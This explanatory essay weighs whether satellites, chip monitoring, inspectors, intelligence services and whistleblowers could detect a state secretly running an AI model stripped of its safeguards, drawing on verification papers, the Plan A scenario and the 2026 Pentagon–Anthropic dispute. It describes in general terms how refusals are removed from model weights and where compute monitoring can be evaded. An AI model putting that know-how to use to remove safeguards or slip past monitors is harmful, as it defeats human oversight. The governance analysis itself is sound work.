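# Whether any oversight regime could detect a state secretly building an unrestricted AI model

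## What would have to be detected, and who would be looking

An unrestricted AI model is a capable model that does whatever its operator asks. Developers train most commercial models to refuse some requests, such as help with a biological weapon, and put filters around them. A government could remove those limits, or obtain a model that never had them, and keep the result secret. AI governance researchers disagree about whether anyone outside such a project would find out. Some think that satellites, chip monitoring, inspectors, spies and insiders would together make concealment risky, while others think a well-prepared state would almost certainly go unnoticed.

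A secret unrestricted AI model is a concern partly because of weapons and partly because of power. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, brings three major threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). A secret unrestricted model bears most directly on the concentration of power. A government that wants to spy on its whole population normally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or tell others. A model that never refuses would reduce that dependence.

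### Weights and safeguards

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. These set how the model prioritises different parts of its input (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), and so define how it behaves. Training from scratch starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model writes and reasons well. For a frontier model, this occupies thousands of specialised AI chips for months. Researchers measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning adjusts finished weights using a much smaller set of examples and a small fraction of the computation.

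Developers produce most refusals through fine-tuning, in which they train the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. This behavior is stored in the model's weights along with everything else it has learned. Filters are separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block some of them. A customer who uses a model over the internet is subject to both, and the company can also monitor the account and close it.

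Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines without installing the filters. Removing the refusals takes slightly more work. The holder can fine-tune the model again on examples in which it complies, or find the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and edit the weights to cancel it. Nothing in the file prevents either change. Özcan and colleagues judge the cost and effort of such changes to be minimal, and they cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else, often without standard tests detecting the change.

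Removing a model's refusals adds no ability and can reduce it, so a project worth hiding has to start from a capable model. Anyone who can put a few questions to a thoroughly stripped model can easily recognise it, but outsiders would not get that chance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, makes the general point that models a developer keeps secret and uses only internally are harder to monitor than released ones.

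### Three routes to an unrestricted model

A state could train a new model and leave the safeguards out. This requires data centres, enough power to run them, cooling, chip orders and a large technical staff. Most research on verification (gathering evidence that a party is keeping to agreed rules) is about this kind of project. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres or training runs, such as a run above an agreed FLOP limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months, because they want a system that leaves smaller-scale work alone.

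Altering an existing model is smaller-scale work. The weights could come from the state's own laboratory, from a supplier that has installed them on a government network, or from a theft. They could also come from the open internet, since several developers publish the weights of capable models and cannot recall them once downloaded. The published models trail the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to narrow. A state that uses a published model may therefore give up some capability to make detection harder. A supplier knows what it delivered and to whom, but a download leaves almost no evidence. Inspectors would then have to look for the chips that run the altered model and the people who know about it. Licence terms are little help. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its published models, but Chinese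 military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

The remaining possibility is to get a version from a developer before the safeguards go in. Every developer has such a version at some stage, because the training that instils refusals comes late. The evidence would be contracts, correspondence and the memories of company staff. Events in the United States in 2026 give some idea of how this might begin. According to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), the Defense Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and had begun deploying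 frontier models tuned for military use. The same month, Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, described Pentagon documents containing that request.

A state may ask for a model with fewer refusals without receiving it, and such a model would still be some way from unrestricted. But a state that went much further in the same direction would leave the same sort of evidence in the files of two organisations, one of them a private company whose employees can resign and talk.

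### The determined state

The hard case for any oversight regime is a state with four assets, called a "determined state" here.

- Chips of its own, on its own premises, so that no cloud company holds a record of what ran on them.
- Staff who can do the work, already have security clearances, and are used to saying nothing about their jobs.
- Secrecy law, which makes talking a crime and lets officials keep budgets and contracts out of public view.
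- Time to prepare. A state that starts before any rules exist can set chips aside before anyone begins counting. Wasil and colleagues call the advanced chips already in circulation, which have no monitoring features built in, "legacy hardware", and they regard it as a problem for any scheme that relies on the chips to report on themselves.

The United States and China have all four. Few other countries do, and it is arguable which ones. Many countries have secrecy laws and cleared engineers, but fewer have the chips. In September 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Most regions do not yet have these.

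A weaker state would have to get its chips or its model from others. If it rents chips, the cloud provider has an account, a payment history and a measure of how heavily the chips are used. If it imports them, customs officers and banks have records, and Wasil and colleagues list both as places to look. If it only buys access to a model that runs on the seller's servers, it never holds the weights and so cannot strip out the model's restrictions. But with a handful of trusted engineers and a modest number of chips, it could download a published model and alter that. Altering a model takes far fewer chips than training a new one or running one on a large scale, for instance to read the messages of an entire population.

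### What rules there are to break

No international agreement now forbids a state from building an unrestricted model. States have mostly held talks, some of them at a high level. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for deliberation, in Geneva in July 2026, with participants from nearly 170 states, and will reconvene it in May 2027. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reviewed the participants' statements and found very little about where states might deal with AI as a risk to peace or security. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, the two presidents agreed that humans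 should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A state could comply with that agreement and still build any model it liked, because the agreement concerns how models are used.

Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out its four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four bans a government's own model, and the compact is still only a proposal. Anything stronger looks distant, given that Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme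 to control AI.

A state that secretly built an unrestricted model today would at most be breaking a contract, a licence or one of its own laws, and domestic AI laws often exempt national security. Discovering the project would therefore not expose a violation of international law.

Researchers have proposed regimes that might detect such a model. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that researches risks from advanced AI, lists what outsiders would need to know: where the AI chips are, what they are doing, and what the resulting AIs can do. Even with all this information, outsiders could miss a model stripped of its safeguards, because stripping changes what a model will do but leaves what it can do roughly unchanged. Baker and colleagues propose a more general scheme that could cover this case. Monitors would establish which models, data and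 code ran on a set of chips, then run whatever tests the rules require, which could include a test for working safeguards. The scheme would apply only to large-scale use, and every large collection of chips would have to be either declared to the monitors or found.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on how well states could verify it. A government that expects its rival to cheat undetected has little reason to sign.

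### Who would be looking

Rival intelligence services have the widest reach and need nobody's permission. They can use satellite and infrared images, electricity data, customs records and bank transfers. They can also recruit agents, break into networks and intercept communications. Much of this works best on large facilities that give off a lot of heat. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the methods a state can use unilaterally are limited when the violation is in software or when the other side is trying hard to hide it. Both conditions would apply to a secret alteration of an existing model, although a recruited insider or a hacked network could still reveal it.

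An international inspectorate, which does not yet exist for AI, would see more but in fewer places. The usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons inspectorate, which can send a team at short notice when a member state raises a suspicion. AI inspectors could match chips against a register, read activity logs and interview staff, ideally in a neutral location with guarantees for their safety. But they could visit only the sites the state let them enter. Baker and colleagues point out that refusing access can itself count as a sign of guilt, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. A cleverer evasion, which Wasil and colleagues mention, is to do the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer, so that inspectors have no reason to ask for entry.

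Domestic legislators and courts can question officials under oath, examine budgets and order the release of documents, which no foreigner can do. The value of these powers varies enormously between countries, and in some they are worth nothing. Where they are effective, they tend to work together with the press. The Intercept, an American news outlet, sued for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported what the outlet obtained. Journalists have the least access of any of these watchers, but they are the only ones whose job is to inform the public.

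Developers know what they sold, and if they host the model, they can see some of how the customer uses it. Once the weights are on a classified network, they may see nothing. They could also lose a large customer by reporting what they know.

All of these watchers depend to some degree on insiders, and the same insider could go to any of them. Wasil and colleagues count employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum, which only another state can offer.

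### Detection, disclosure and response

Detection happens when someone outside the project gets good evidence that it exists. Disclosure happens when that evidence becomes public or reaches a body that can act on it. Response is whatever anyone then does, such as imposing sanctions, issuing a court order, cutting funding or starting a matching project. Discussions of verification often fail to distinguish these, although Wasil and colleagues explicitly leave response for other work.

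Of those who might detect a secret model, a rival's spies are the least likely to disclose it. Publishing an intercepted message reveals that they can read the other side's communications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have its monitoring body rely on member states' intelligence services, which guard their methods, and it concedes that even those services may struggle to find a clandestine effort. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence is also hard for third parties to check, so an accusation based on it may not convince anyone who doubted it. The rival may also see more advantage in staying quiet. It could raise the matter privately, try to steal the weights, or start its own unrestricted model. In that last case, detection would lead to a second secret model and leave the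 first state's citizens uninformed.

Official channels for insiders can also keep their reports from the public. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe are non-public to protect sensitive information, so a report would go to the verifying side and stay there. A newspaper can publish on the word of two frightened sources, but the government can deny everything, and readers can't tell a true story from a false alarm.

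Which of these failures matters depends on who is worried. A rival government that fears for the military balance needs only to know about the project, even if that knowledge stays secret. Citizens who fear their own government need the evidence to reach a court, a legislature or the press at home, and it helps them very little if only a foreign government knows. A legislative committee that learns of the project in closed session may be able to cut off its funding, but secrecy law keeps its members from telling voters why.

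## The case that combined monitoring would make concealment risky

People who think a secret AI project would probably come to light usually accept that a capable state could beat any single method of monitoring. They argue that combining methods makes concealment risky because one failure would be enough to expose the project. The state would have to evade satellites, chip records, inspectors and foreign spies, and keep all its staff quiet, for as long as the project lasts.

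Evading one monitoring method can also expose the project to detection by another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Only a few companies have built one, so the state might have to hire one of them, whose employees would then know about the project. The state could dig a bunker instead, but that too would probably cost more and involve more people than an ordinary building.

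### Six layers of verification

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, verifiers have four tasks when checking what each side declares about its chips. They must confirm that the chips did the declared work, that the models, data and code involved meet the rules, that the declared data centres did no other work, and that no large collection of chips is missing from the declarations. The RAND paper describes six "layers", each a group of similar methods that could do all four tasks without help from the other layers.

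AI chips could use built-in security features to log their own work. One such feature, secure boot, allows a chip to run only approved system software. This software could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a given model, or which model produced a given output. This would give verifiers a clearer view than any other layer of monitoring. But they would rely on hardware that the suspected state owns, and researchers on small budgets have broken such features in leading companies' products more than once. Fixing the flaws might mean replacing millions of chips.

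Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that verifiers can compare it with what the declared work should produce. Analog sensors measure things like power draw, which verifiers use to estimate the chips' total computation and check whether the declared work accounts for it. Verifiers also re-run random pieces of the declared work on computers they trust.

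The other layers depend on people. In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had told the verifiers. They would also meet the verifiers regularly in person, which would make it harder for the employer to keep a would-be informant away. Interviews could catch even people who intend to reveal nothing, because a group may not tell an agreed lie convincingly. The last layer is national intelligence. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

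The layers differ a good deal in how much cooperation they need and how soon they could start.

| Layer | What the monitored state must allow | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Approved software on its chips, and inspections for tampering | Some versions are common, but probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices in its data centres, and traffic that verifiers can decrypt | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
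| Analog sensors | Sensors in its data centres, possibly one per chip, and confidential re-running of its work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Regular contact between its staff and verifiers | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Questions to its staff within an agreed scope | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |

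A regime that started next year would therefore rely mostly on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* supports this, rating human sources, from spies to unintentional leaks, as highly feasible in under a year. These methods work because large groups find it hard to keep secrets, and training a frontier model involves a large group. In the developers' own papers, Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

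Baker and colleagues want several layers of monitoring because each one rests on different assumptions. If every method depended on the chips' security, a single hidden flaw could defeat them all. But learning to fake power readings would not help a state stop an engineer from reporting the project.

The layers can also protect one another. To bypass the chips' security features, a state might need people to find or design a vulnerability, tamper with chips by hand, or slip an altered design into a chipmaking machine. Any of those people could reveal the evasion, even if they knew nothing about the AI project. One expert with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because it needs several rounds of approval.

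Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator needs to defeat verification at only one of the four tasks and will pick the one where verification is weakest. The regime as a whole is then about as likely to detect the violation as it is to succeed at that task. The state therefore has to defeat every channel that covers the place where it chose to work, but no others.

Even excellent sensors in declared data centres are of little use if the work happens in an undeclared one. The verifiers would then depend on records of where chips went, on intelligence and on insiders. Chips that stopped working unless the verifiers regularly reauthorised them would help, but making such chips tamper-proof is still a major technical problem.

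A single ambiguous sign, well short of proof, can be enough for verifiers to act. According to Baker and colleagues, they could ask the state for an explanation, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, or demand that the state pause the chips in question. A state planning a secret project can't know which small mistake would start that process.

### Looking for a project nobody has declared

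*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a MIRI paper, catalogues 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance with a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Twelve are for organisations already known to do high-risk AI work, five are for declared chips, three would limit the spread of dangerous models and methods, and eight are for covert projects.

Scher ranked the mechanisms in each group by a rough judgement of their costs and benefits, and put whistleblowers first in the covert group. The model for paying them is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An offer of asylum could extend to the whistleblower's family.

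Intelligence agencies can look for secret AI projects in two ways. They can watch people and organisations known to have the skills, for instance by checking financial records for chip rentals or unusual hiring. They can also search for projects that nobody suspects yet, as they once searched for secret weapons programmes. Scher expects this search to be harder for AI, because data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

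Interviews and international search warrants have precedents in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its member states have no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, but no state has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how a suspected state would respond to one.

The other three mechanisms in the group are more speculative. Leaders could publicly order their officials to report violations, as the head of the CIA did in 1973 when he told employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Investigators could run sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. They could also use lie detector tests. The CIA and the National Security Agency require these tests for their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

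None of the eight depends much on what the covert project is for. An engineer can report a model with its safeguards removed as easily as one with new abilities, provided the engineer knows about the model and the rules forbid it, so the covert group is more useful for detecting an unrestricted model than much of the rest of the catalogue.

Scher also acknowledges that monitoring could miss small-scale research. About half of the new methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Few consumers own that much, but Scher calls it "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

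*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concludes that intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that those above 100,000 are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also concludes that concealing 100,000 would be difficult, but adds that watchers could not rule out concealment with full confidence if the state were actively trying.

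Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem and that whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the best means of detecting covert projects. Both rely largely on people, and covert projects may come to involve fewer of them. Once AI systems can do most AI research on their own, a covert research project needs chips but hardly any human experts.

As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest training automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An unrestricted model would not do this because someone has removed its refusals, but they note that the person who did so could tell others about the violation.

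### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that describes a working oversight regime in detail. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States makes good decisions throughout, while everyone else behaves naturally and cheats when it benefits them. The United States and China agree to slow AI development, and they delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

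Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is possible because few companies can design them and few factories can make them. They then locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much power as a small city, and the chipmakers' customer records help trace the rest. Finally, the two countries move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.

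Alexander estimates that the necessary monitoring equipment is one to two years away. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare.

The plan assumes that monitoring would not find everything. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could get hold of between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

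So even this group, which is among the most confident in verification, thinks a determined state could hide hundreds of thousands of chips. This worries the group less because it thinks a project of that size would fall behind. Computing power is a main driver of AI progress, and the covert project would have one chip for every 400 in the world, or about one for every 200 that the scenario devotes to AI research and development.

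The hidden project could still benefit from better methods leaked from the declared laboratories. Plan A tries to limit this by relying mostly on more chips for progress and holding back new methods, because methods, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. Auditors would also monitor how people use the best declared models, so that the hidden project could not easily use them for its own research.

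According to Alexander, the group calculated that it would take more than a decade for the hidden chips to produce an AI that could improve itself rapidly and give its owner a decisive advantage. In the comments below Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone replying on behalf of the team estimated a chance of around 10% that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts before 2040 without detection, and a chance of about 50% that the deal itself would collapse or badly degrade by then.

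A decade is also a long time to keep a project secret. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that most AI chips break after about five years. If so, a hidden project would have to replace its chips while foreign auditors were watching the factories. The same commenter estimated an over 70% chance that spies would uncover a covert project, but assumed a world that had already dismantled its chip industry and in which both powers were frightened of AI.

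These numbers are informed guesses. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain. Some of its confidence about the late 2030s comes from better lie detectors. Baker and colleagues accept that such technology would make interviews more reliable, but decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. The estimate of hidden chips assumes the diversion starts one year before the deal, so a state that began earlier might do better.

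### A project that does not need to keep up

Plan A is meant to stop a rival from secretly building a better model than anyone else's. The 10% estimate is the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and reaches AI better than top experts. It does not apply to a state that only wants obedience from a model it already has, because that state doesn't need to outdo its rivals. The chance that a project simply stays hidden must be higher, perhaps much higher, since most projects that escape detection might never produce AI that capable.

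The hidden stock in Plan A, half a million H100-equivalents, may be too small to win a race, but it is a lot of capacity for running a finished model, which Scher notes takes relatively few chips. It is more than 60,000 times the size of a cluster that Scher considers effectively undetectable. A state could hide far less than Plan A allows for and still have a useful unrestricted model.

Some of the mechanisms in Scher's catalogue would also be poorly suited to detecting the removal of safeguards. Testing models for unexplained gains in ability would not reveal it, because removing safeguards produces no such gains. Reviewing training on monitored chips for new methods would not reveal it either, because existing methods are enough. A list of approved models would be more useful, since declared chips that ran only those models would not run an altered one. But each chip would have to prove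 which model it was running, which is difficult with today's proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people copying films and music, which has a poor record.

Part of the case still holds. Under a working agreement, the state could not run the altered model at scale in its declared data centres without deceiving the auditors, so it would have to use hidden chips. Reading a whole population's messages might take enough hidden chips to fall within the scope of Baker and colleagues' layers, which cover running models as well as training them.

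Smaller uses, such as planning a few cyberattacks, would probably go undetected. Baker and colleagues think that a small deployment could fall within the margin of error of analog sensors, and that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence are unlikely to be reliable when so few people need to take part. They think chip security features and network taps might still work, for instance if the weights stayed encrypted and only monitored chips could decrypt them. But someone would have to set this up before the state obtained an unencrypted copy.

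Plan A includes precautions against AI systems escaping that might also help with this. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices. These measures would make it harder for a state to move a new model to a hidden site, at least while foreign auditors were present. The state could still use weights it had copied before the deal or downloaded from the internet, but its unrestricted model would become increasingly outdated unless it improved the model in secret or risked removing a newer one.

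A rival government could take some comfort from that, because its own declared models would be ahead and it could use them for defence. But for some operations, an older model that complies is more useful than a newer one that refuses.

The other state's citizens have less reason to feel reassured, because a model can read their messages and pick out dissidents even if it is weaker than the best models abroad. Plan A would give the public access to the newest declared models, which might help people protect themselves. But its auditors would serve to reassure two governments about each other. If both governments wanted obedient models for use at home, neither would have much reason to expose the other.

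## The case that a determined state would go undetected

Sceptics of detection point out that most monitoring needs the monitored state's permission. Of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme, only national intelligence can work without it. The state decides whether sensors go into its data centres, whether inspectors may enter and which employees may talk to them. It also writes the domestic law that defines a violation. Network taps and staff interviews have different technical weaknesses, but the same ministry could refuse both.

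A state's refusal to admit inspectors suggests guilt only if innocent states usually let them in. States with serious militaries tend to keep foreigners out of their classified computing sites whatever they are doing there, so a state with an unrestricted model could refuse and give the same reasons it always has.

### Nothing new to see

If a defence ministry already runs an ordinary model on a classified network and holds the weights, a few of its cleared engineers could copy them, remove the refusals and load the altered copy onto the same machines. The ministry would need no new buildings, chips or contracts, so satellite images, customs records and bank records would show nothing unusual. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one AI model for another on a classified network takes minutes, though retraining the people who rely on it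 takes much longer.

Sceptics would say that the only serious risk of exposure left is a recruited engineer or a hacked network, and that the state already runs that risk with all its other secrets.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that "meaningful verification regimes are almost impossible against an adversary regime" because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, which leaves an inspector with nothing to count. (They note that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section quoted here and that they edited it.) They also expect the rule of law to hold the United States to any agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China ignored it.

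Their historical examples support a narrower claim. They recall that the other parties to the Versailles Treaty detected Germany's violations but lacked the political will to respond. They also cite the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms treaties, but that record is known only because someone found the violations. It leaves out any that nobody found, so it can't show how common those were. Still, these treaties mostly dealt with troops, factories and missiles, which are harder to hide than an edited file.

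### What the law leaves out

A regulator can look for violations only where the law applies. The European Union's AI Act, one of the most extensive AI laws anywhere, exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "with or without modification" exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exemption, in Article 2(3), applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. Because it also covers modified systems, a defence ministry could take a commercial system, strip out its safeguards and use the result for defence alone without being subject to the Act.

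The exemption depends on the word "exclusively". According to the Act's preamble, a military system also used for civilian purposes or ordinary law enforcement is subject to the Act. So a ministry that lent its unrestricted model to the police would probably be breaking the law. But a regulator would first have to learn about the loan, and the military, over which the Act gives it no authority, would hold the evidence. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI similarly excludes national defence and does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

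Classification keeps out most of the people who might look for a secret project. In the United States, access to classified information requires a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", as judged by the officials who hold the information. An ordinary auditor has none of these, and a foreign inspector is even less likely to get them. The state can clear a few auditors, but it chooses them and can prosecute them for publishing what they find. A 2009 executive order forbids American officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of the law, but that is little help if the project is legal.

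An international agreement could close some of these gaps, but the states it covers would have to consent to it. Scher suggests that an international judge could approve searches for secret AI research, and that the host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment. He also suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews, to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. Both provisions would make states more willing to sign, but an engineer is unlikely to describe a secret state project with an official of that state in the room.

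### Inspections that no state has demanded

The Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice "challenge inspection" is probably the strongest right of access in any major arms treaty. No member has demanded one since the convention came into force in 1997.

The threat of inspection may have been enough to deter states from cheating. Or governments may find a formal challenge too risky, because they might be wrong, reveal what their spies know, or receive a challenge in return. The history fits both explanations. In 2018, Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent and of having a secret programme to make such agents. It asked the convention's inspectors to identify the substance, but did not demand an inspection in Russia.

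The detailed rules would also suit AI badly. After the inspectors reach the country, the state has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Until then, they can check goods vehicles leaving the site but can't search people. Once they are inside, the state may protect its secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion some other way.

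These rules make sense for chemical weapons because a production line is hard to dismantle in four days and nerve agents leave residues that inspectors can sample. But an engineer can carry a model's weights out on a portable drive and wipe the original within hours, and an inspector who may not use the computers can't find out whether a model refuses any requests. An AI treaty could set shorter deadlines and forbid states from logging off their computers before an inspection, but states would have to accept far more than they have for chemical weapons.

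### Why states refuse access

States have reasons to keep inspectors out even when they are following the rules. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this with a trade-off, which Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) applies to AI. To trust an agreement, each side must see enough of the other's activity to know that it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely give, the two can't reach a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

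Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. In Iraq, the fear was more than an excuse. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Daley's main example is the dispute over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. The inspections were necessary because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations. The gap of four visits a year was not the only obstacle, since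 the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

An AI agreement could likewise cover only what outsiders can see. Daley's example of a demanding agreement would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computation, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that. Inspectors in 1963 could also have used tremors to decide where to go, whereas an altered model gives off no such signal.

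To confirm that a military model still has its safeguards, inspectors would have to ask it many questions, and the answers would reveal what the model knows and does well. Inspectors could use AI to learn more from the records they receive, but Daley warns that better analysis would extract more of the host's secrets along with the evidence of compliance. Better detection could therefore make states less willing to allow inspections.

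Inspectors can sometimes check compliance without learning a state's secrets. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in each other's country for years, checking what left without learning much about what went on inside. The closest equivalent for AI might be a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The host state could use it to prove that a machine was running an approved model without showing inspectors how the model worked. But this would cover only the machines the state had shown them, and it could run an altered copy on another one.

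Daley also doubts that both sides would always want an agreement. If a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A state may not need to hide. If no law forbids an obedient model, officials can ask a supplier for one and classify the details. In 2026, the American public saw part of how such negotiations work because one went badly wrong. The dispute was about contract terms, and only indirectly about what the model would refuse.

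The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

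In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on an internal platform called GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to give in, or the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

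Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it the same day. The formal designation followed within days, and an internal memorandum of 5 March gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the company wanted to constrain the military beyond what the law required and to have a say in operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military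 would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. It later dropped that claim and said the danger was that the company might tamper with updates. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the designation on broader grounds, arguing that the military can't plan with confidence if a supplier of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

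On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. The ruling protected Anthropic's right to object in public, but gave nobody outside the Pentagon a say in which models the military runs or what limits they have.

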